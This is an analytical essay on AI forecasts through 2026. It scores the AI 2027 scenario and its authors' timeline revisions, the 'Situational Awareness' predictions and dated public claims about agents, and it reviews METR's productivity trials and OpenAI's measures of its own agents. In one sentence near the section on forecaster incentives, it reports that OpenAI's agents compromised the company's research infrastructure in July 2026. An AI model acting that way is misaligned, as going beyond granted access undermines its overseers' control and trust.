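| Pace multiplier | Implied date for Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | Early 2028 |
| 0.65 | Late 2027 |
| 0.75 | Mid-2027 |
| 0.90 | Early 2027 |

The authors' own forecasts were slower than the scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about five years after publication, while the scenario reached that point in about two. At a constant pace, that implies a multiplier of about 0.4. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, which implies a multiplier of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Actual progress, at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace, was therefore much faster than Lifland expected and close to what Kokotajlo expected.

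The August review also covered the scenario's events for 2026. Lifland and colleagues considered the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives top priority to acquiring computing power, but there was no sign of either. The section did correctly put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones.

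### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' changing forecasts in unusual detail. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates are medians except in the last row.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
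| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The 2025 move to later dates came partly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because its authors now expected AI to help less before then.

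Journalists overstated the change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the scenario's 2027 date with a new forecast of the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that such comparisons use the most likely year from the old forecast but the median from the new one. Several articles had also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median AGI date had moved back by between two and three years.

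In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the later dates as a retreat and wrote that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade. That was a fair reading of a median at the end of 2030, but it was out of date within months.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their AC dates forward by about a year and a half, citing METR's new task suite and the faster growth it measured. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one.

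The August update added two ways of dating AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, AC requires U, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift (u) of 2, a target uplift (U) of 20 and a doubling time (d) of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. With the 5-month doubling time but a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date is spring 2030.

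All the methods gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But each author chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set each method's inputs without knowing one another's results.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced a much larger change. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, they inferred that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario had placed that speedup five months later. In August, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

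They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That method is fragile because it relies on a few unusual runs of a model that had just failed. The extrapolations also provide little independent support, since many of them rely on the same evidence from Anthropic.

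### Good updating or instability

The revisions can be defended as good updating because the authors had new evidence each time. In 2025 they found errors in their model and learned that AI had helped programmers less than they thought, so they moved their dates later. In 2026 agents improved faster than they expected, so they moved them earlier. Their ranges were also wide enough to always include 2027. In August, for example, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

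If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, their next revision is predictable, and they should have made it already. Kokotajlo and Lifland revised in both directions in 2025 and 2026, which counts in their favour, but their earlier records look worse. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, with every recorded change towards an earlier date. In those years, both apparently reacted too little to each piece of evidence.

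The forecasts were arguably unstable, because the later revisions largely cancelled out. In November 2026 the authors gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's starting estimate in April 2025. Lifland also moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, although progress that year, at 65% of the scenario's pace, was faster than the 2031 date required.

One test for overreaction uses a forecaster's successive probabilities on a yes-or-no question. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the squared changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Moving from 50% to 20% and then up to 60% already adds up to 0.25 (0.09 + 0.16), with the question still open. One such record could be bad luck, but a long series of them would show overreaction. The headline dates can't be tested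 this way, because the milestone changed from superhuman coder to AC and then to SAR.

The November surprise should also have lowered their confidence in the model. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model in August and thought the acceleration had a 40% chance of happening if the model was wrong. The acceleration had only a 4% chance under the model, so after seeing it happen, that person should be only about 47% confident in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

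The April and August revisions are easy to defend, because they drew on several kinds of data and moved the dates by moderate amounts. The November revision is riskier, because if the total speed-up was at the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, the old model would have been much less wrong. Cotra's March forecast had already shown the risk of adjusting fully to one striking measurement. It will be clearer by the end of 2027 whether the authors made the same mistake.

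Because of the weaknesses in the original model, the pseudonymous critic titotal advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the group had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions are reasonable. A model makes its assumptions visible, but if its forecast dates move by years within months, it is a poor basis for any plan that depends on a particular date.

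### "Situational Awareness" and the remote worker

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It argues mostly from trends rather than telling a story, but it also gives dates for its predictions about a wide range of events. Its main claim about agents is that by about 2027 they would resemble a "drop-in remote worker". A company could bring one in like a new employee, and it would message colleagues, use the company's software and work alone for weeks on a large project.

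*How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026) evaluated the essay in March 2026. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it over two rounds. A reader then built a scorecard that is updated as evidence comes in. The table gives the scorecard's verdicts as of mid-2026 and omits two predictions that were too early to grade.

| Claim | Mid-2026 verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
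| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the stated rates | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the forecast |
| Open models fall behind and the US keeps a lasting lead | Wrong |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |

The first verdict is generous because it relies mostly on high benchmark scores for knowledge work and coding. In Epoch AI's tests on actual work tasks, even the leading models fell short of the standard for an employee. The scorecard's assessment of AI researchers was more cautious, noting that no agent had shown it could do research from start to finish without help.

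The remote worker prediction could also come true by one measure but not another. If METR's 50% horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach roughly 13 working weeks by the end of 2027. That would satisfy the claim about working alone for weeks. But few employers would keep someone who failed half of their long projects, and the essay doesn't specify a success rate.

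Aschenbrenner also argued that companies might put off adapting their work to weaker agents, so much of the economic effect would arrive suddenly once an agent could work as a true remote worker. This is plausible, but it means that slow adoption before 2027 doesn't count against the forecast, so the claim is very hard to test before its deadline.

The verdict on the revenue prediction depends partly on who is grading. Harris called it the clearest miss, since the essay predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't bad, and Harris softened the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July. Aschenbrenner's prediction was for a single large company, so his date was too early, though it was nearly right for the two combined.

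Another commenter said the evaluation had neglected the essay's central claim, that the US and China would enter an AI arms race. The commenter saw no sign of such a race. Harris added a section on China. The first version had covered the essay's most measurable claims well but gave too little weight to this one, which the essay's policy advice depended on.

### Misses that a slower pace can't explain

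The AI Futures Project's grading method has a similar weakness. The graders first judge whether events are "roughly on track" or heading in a different direction, and they calculate a pace only if events are on track. They don't say in advance what would count as a different direction, so a low benchmark score, a late valuation and a merger of Chinese AI projects that hasn't happened can all look like delays. But the Chinese government may never merge its AI projects, in which case no pace multiplier will give the right date for the merger.

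The early chapters also can't show whether the later ones are right. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Many people who reject the predicted speedup expected much the same agents in 2025: useful for coding, unreliable elsewhere and improving quickly. If two views give the same probability to what happened, the outcome doesn't favor either. These views differ on how much AI speeds up its own development, which was among the quantities the authors could measure least well.

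## Public promises and doubts about agents, 2023 to 2026

Few people read a scenario as long as *AI 2027*. Most forecasts about agents reach the public as a sentence from an interview, blog post or press release, often from someone who sells AI or has built a following by criticising it. These sentences usually include a date, but rarely a probability or a criterion for judging whether the forecast came true.

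The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, and a wave of promises about agents followed. A user typed in a goal, such as growing an online business. The program asked GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out, and sent back the result before asking for another. A step might be searching the web or writing a file. Within weeks AutoGPT was among the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and enthusiasts wrote about companies that would run themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering.

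AutoGPT often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the program can't recover from a mistake, a 50-step job succeeds only 8% of the time. METR later estimated that that version of GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about four minutes. The enthusiasts were right about the design, since today's coding agents run a similar loop with much better models. But few of them said when it would work, so there is no way to measure how early they were.

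Manus, a Chinese agent launched in 2025, drew a similar reaction. One poster predicted it would "replace 50% of all white collar jobs" within six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts, marks the prediction as false.

### Dated statements from both sides

The table covers statements by company leaders, researchers and critics. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Gartner advises companies on technology. Some of the confident statements are taken from articles by Marcus, their best-known critic. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* quoted Elon Musk's 2024 forecast to contrast it with Marcus's own, and *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) collected what Altman and Amodei had promised for the year.

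A forecast counts as wrong if the predicted event hadn't happened by the deadline, even if it happened soon afterwards. The State of AI Report applies the same rule to its own predictions.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | State in early December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Did not happen | Wrong |
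| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Many programmers used agents by then; few other workers did | Right for coding only |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI can do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional" can | End of 2025 | Depends on the field and the task | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code that October | Wrong on most readings |
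| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not reached | Wrong unless it arrives within weeks |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | 50% horizon of 12 hours in February; 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May | Right at 50% success, wrong at 80% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by one model in October | Too cautious |
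| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" to have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" to have "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | OpenAI reports strong progress | Open |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable" | End of 2025 | True of most agents; coding agents were already useful | Mostly right |
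| Marcus, January 2025 | Possibly "the year in which valuations for major AI companies start to fall" | End of 2025 | OpenAI's rose sharply | Wrong |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | End of 2027 | Deadline not reached | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | "the decade of agents" | About 2035 | He thought coding agents worked by December 2025 | Open |
| Marcus, late 2025 | "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" | End of 2027 | Correct so far | Open |

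Small changes in wording can change these verdicts. Altman wrote that agents *may* join the workforce, but NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that he had predicted they would. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) counted him wrong because fully autonomous AIs had not entered the workforce, although he had not said "fully autonomous". The same article put the deadline for Amodei's prediction at the end of 2025, about three months later than he had.

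In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport also judged that Altman's forecast had failed. Agents had become good at programming, and the industry expected that skill to carry over to other office work. Newport's counterexample is ChatGPT agent, which spent fourteen minutes trying to select an item from a drop-down menu on a property website and failed. His verdict is fair for office work in general but too harsh for programming, where Claude Code was already selling well. Strictly speaking, no outcome could have refuted Altman's forecast, because he said only what may happen.

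### Whether AI writes 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

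After the six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that the forecast had not come true across the industry. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted the forecast more charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and still judged it wrong. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, mainly counted merged code, which engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. Two later sources give higher shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the company's own figure for May 2026, and Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written for the forecast's first anniversary, guessed the share for all code worldwide.

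| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All software | September 2025 | Below 90% | ITPro |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | October 2025 | About 90% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
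| All software | March 2026 | Possibly above 90% | Daring Fireball |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

The forecast could be considered roughly right in 2025 only by the broadest count or the most selective one. Most people measure how much code an engineer writes by how much is merged, and by that measure Anthropic was far short of 90%.

Amodei still defended the forecast in October 2025, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the first answer. The confusion continued in 2026, when the news site The Decoder put Claude's share at over 90% in a headline but gave Anthropic's figure of over 80% in the article.

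The forecast was wrong mainly about speed. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code still rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in 15 months. Redwood estimated that a reasonable version of the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true. If Anthropic reached 90% in June 2026, at the end of that range, the pace multiplier was 0.4 or less (the forecast six months divided by 15).

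Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would not have shown how much of programmers' work AI had taken over. Daring Fireball points out that people use AI to write programs that nobody would have written otherwise. If programmers write as many lines as before and AI writes ten times as many, AI's share is 10/11, or about 91%, even though it has replaced none of their work.

Anthropic's figures raise the same problem. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the engineer wrote 1.6 times the total daily output of 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the engineer wrote only 0.8 times that output. Engineers may therefore have written more code themselves than before, or less, depending on a ten-point difference in Claude's share. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review the work, which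 suggests that Claude's true share was well above 80% or that line counts are a poor guide to who did what.

The effect on productivity is even harder to infer. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

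### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's forecast has a clearer outcome, but the company changed how it described the claim. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling the intern-level assistant a goal.

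If the intern now exists, a prediction that called it "plausible" has a Brier score of 0.64 if the word meant a 20% chance, or 0.16 if it meant 60%. A goal can't be scored this way, since a company can sensibly set a goal that it expects to miss.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had given no such criterion in the livestream.

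Much of the published evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent usage spent more than $600 a day on them at public prices. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. But planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

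An agent that spends six hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total running time as one that spends six hours on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't mean that they could replace three researchers.

Press coverage treated the announcement as a company claim. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. It also stressed that the definition only requires the system to do well-defined tasks that last days instead of months, with a person steering. Neither outlet could test the system.

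Evidence from outside OpenAI makes it believable that the system sometimes completes tasks of a few days. METR's November 2026 results put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. But OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon that Naam cites is only about 12 minutes, and OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. The claim is reasonable if it means that the system can do such tasks with help, but OpenAI hasn't shown that a researcher could hand over a three-day task and expect the system to finish it.

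The 2028 target could lead to the same argument. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The company could prevent much of the argument by publishing a set of tasks, a required success rate and a limit on human help now, and by letting an outside group run the test.

### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus is unusual among public critics in publishing numbered predictions and later scoring them. His list for 2025 had 25 predictions, sorted by confidence. Late that year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

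Many of his predictions were easy to get right, such as that language models would keep making things up, that copyright lawsuits would continue and that the US would still have little AI regulation. Someone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have done nearly as well. That expectation was still useful in a year when Musk was predicting AI smarter than any human.

His prediction about agents was better than most. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, which supports his claim that agents would be "far from reliable". He allowed an exception for "very narrow use cases", but the exceptions include programming, which is not very narrow. One of his less confident predictions, that valuations would fall, was wrong.

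A larger review by davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts against the evidence available in March 2026. More claims were right than wrong, and Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. However, this method gives extra weight to claims he repeated, so one correct point made in 40 posts could count 40 times.

Marcus's clearest long-term test is a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists tasks such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The science task may be the hardest to judge, because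 people can disagree about which discoveries are Nobel-calibre and how much human involvement counts as little.

### Doubts that events overtook

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was over-predicting and that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year. He meant agents that a company could use like an employee or intern. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough for this, couldn't use computers well enough and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said that the problems were difficult but solvable and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

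His doubt came partly from experience. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, years before language models were good enough for the task. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn. He concluded that researchers had repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early.

Within months, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that he thought they had crossed a threshold of coherence the month before. In February he wrote, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some caveats. His ten-year forecast may still be right, because an agent that programs well is not yet a general employee. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he came across Karpathy's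 interview. Willison (2025) explains that the two of them were using different definitions.

Others shared Karpathy's doubts. In late 2025, Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* described how predictions of imminent AGI had gone out of fashion, and quoted a White House adviser who wrote that "timelines keep expanding". But by April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their predicted dates for automated coding earlier by about a year and a half.

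Some people who took fast progress seriously were also too cautious. In 2025 Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to double about every 170 days, which would bring it to two working weeks around the start of 2028. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach that length in March 2027, about ten months earlier than Greenblatt expected. OpenAI expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

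### Gartner's two forecasts

Gartner (2025) blamed the cancellations it expected on rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real product, and accused many of the rest of relabelling chatbots and older automation tools. These reasons are sensible, but the forecast is hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other software projects, because a 40% cancellation rate may be normal for new technology. Gartner also didn't define a project or explain how it would count projects that companies quietly abandon.

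The same press release also contained optimistic forecasts that, by 2028, agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own and 33% of business applications would include agentic AI. Two months later, Gartner (2025) forecast a higher share at an earlier date, with 40% of business applications including task-specific agents by the end of 2026. "Task-specific agents" may be a looser category than "agentic AI", so both forecasts could come true, but each announcement read alone gives a very different impression of what Gartner expected.

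### What speakers gain, and what they control

A bold forecast can help a company raise money, recruit staff and win customers. Redwood argues that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. But he also had a reason to be careful, because Anthropic wants governments to trust its warnings about dangerous AI.

Skeptics can profit from their predictions too. Marcus had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025, and every failed promise gave him something to write about. A critic who predicts each year that AGI won't arrive will be right until it does. Gartner can sell advice based on either view. In June it warned clients that their projects might fail, and in August it warned that software executives had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind.

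A forecaster's motives are a poor guide to the size or direction of the forecast's error. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to exaggerate what its models would discover in 2026, but its forecast was too low. Redwood also worries that criticising missed forecasts will discourage company leaders from making specific ones, so it wants to praise leaders who make short-term predictions that others can check.

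A forecaster's control over the outcome affects how to read the forecast. Marcus can't make agents less reliable by writing about them, but OpenAI can assign researchers and computing power to its own target, define success and choose when to announce it. Anthropic can raise the share of its code that Claude writes by encouraging staff to use Claude for everything. Both companies also see their models long before the public does.

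An insider's forecast is therefore partly a plan. If it comes true, that may show only that the company can carry out its plans, not that it can predict what rivals or customers will do. A miss is more informative, because the company fell short despite its advantages, as Ford did with its promised driverless car. Companies can also slow their own work in ways that no outsider could foresee by extrapolating a trend. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

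### Why quotations give no error rate

*2025 in AI predictions* judges 12 forecasts about 2025 and finds one right, one partly right, and ten wrong or mostly wrong. Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 for the same year, and the State of AI Report counts 48% of its forecasts since 2018 as hits. These rates differ so much largely because the forecasts were chosen in different ways. The collection consists of specific, notable predictions, and its author warns that people who make those tend to expect impressive AI soon. Marcus chose statements he was confident about, many of which predicted little change.

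Collections of quotations also leave out forgotten forecasts, just as lists of famous predictions from earlier decades do. If company leaders made 200 dated forecasts about agents in a year and a writer collected seven that failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 100%. Collecting more failures would raise the lower limit but leave the upper limit at 100%.

Even with a complete list of forecasts, counting how many were right would require care. Most forecasts for 2025 depended partly on how fast the best models improved that year, so ten failures could result from the same mistake about that pace. Altman's sentence could count as one forecast or two, because he wrote both that agents might join the workforce and that they might materially change what companies produce.

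## Experiments and records of agents at work

Most recent forecasts about agents predict benchmark scores or task lengths because these are easy to check. But forecasters care about these measures mainly because they expect better agents to speed up real work. In early 2025, METR tested that expectation directly by timing programmers with and without AI.

### A trial with experienced programmers

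*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. The programmers listed a total of 246 real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.

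The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When it was allowed, programmers could use any AI tools, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

Earlier field studies had measured output, such as lines of code or the number of submissions, and found that AI raised it by 14–51%. But AI can raise those numbers by making code wordier or splitting one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before assigning them and measuring only how long they took.

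| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

Tasks took almost twice as long as the experts predicted, even though the experts knew the study's design and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The programmers had used the tools on their own projects for months, but even after the trial they wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

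Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code and the size of the projects. Someone new to a project has more to gain from AI, and laboratory studies with simpler, self-contained tasks had found that it saved time. The study had only 16 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra time they took with AI ran from 2% to 39%. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores in early 2025 were a poor guide to how much AI helped experts with familiar code, but it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general.

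### The follow-up

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed programmers up materially, and that the true effect was larger than the effect in the raw data. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to make that work much faster.

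Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI for all ten would cut the total from 600 minutes to 480, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps three of the four suitable tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 390 minutes instead of 420, and the measured saving is only 7%.

Many programmers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. If someone works on two one-hour tasks in parallel and finishes both after 90 minutes, a timer on each task shows a 50% slowdown, although the pair took 30 minutes less than they would have one after the other. METR therefore judged the trial's design unreliable and began looking for alternatives, such as having software analyse the transcripts of coding agents.

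The slowdown measured in 2025 is out of date, but no equally careful measurement has replaced it. The experts who forecast large savings were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but their forecasts may hold for tools from only a year or two later.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Companies can also learn how useful agents are from the work their staff already give them. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of the workplace success rate, the share of research tasks delegated by its staff that agents finish without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task.

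| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had explained in September that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would need, but nobody timed people on these tasks. It also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can greatly affect the reported success rate. For example, if the classifier found 37 successes, 43 failures and 20 uncertain cases among 100 sessions, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

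Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single average hides this difference, as would a forecast that "agents will do half of research tasks".

Agents can seem to improve because researchers change which tasks they delegate. OpenAI reported that the use of agents for monitoring had grown notably between January and August. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and work on the code that runs finished models, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If monitoring rises from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without agents getting better at either.

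The bias could also make the published trend understate the improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level work, and even among two-to-four-hour tasks, they may now delegate vaguer ones than they did in March. OpenAI could check this by giving its October agents a fixed sample of the March tasks.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. This spending shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth a lot of computing power, but it doesn't show how much of their work the company keeps.

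### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the real tasks that agents can do. METR has not measured a time horizon for every recent model, so he uses horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes as covering more than 40 benchmarks. He then divides a model's estimated horizon by its horizon in the company's own work, both at 80% success.

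| Horizon compared with the workplace one | Ratio at OpenAI | Ratio at Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converted from the ECI, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Converted from the ECI, for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google imply that the ECI conversion gave the companies' own models horizons of six to seven hours. This assumes that Naam used the same workplace horizons throughout, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

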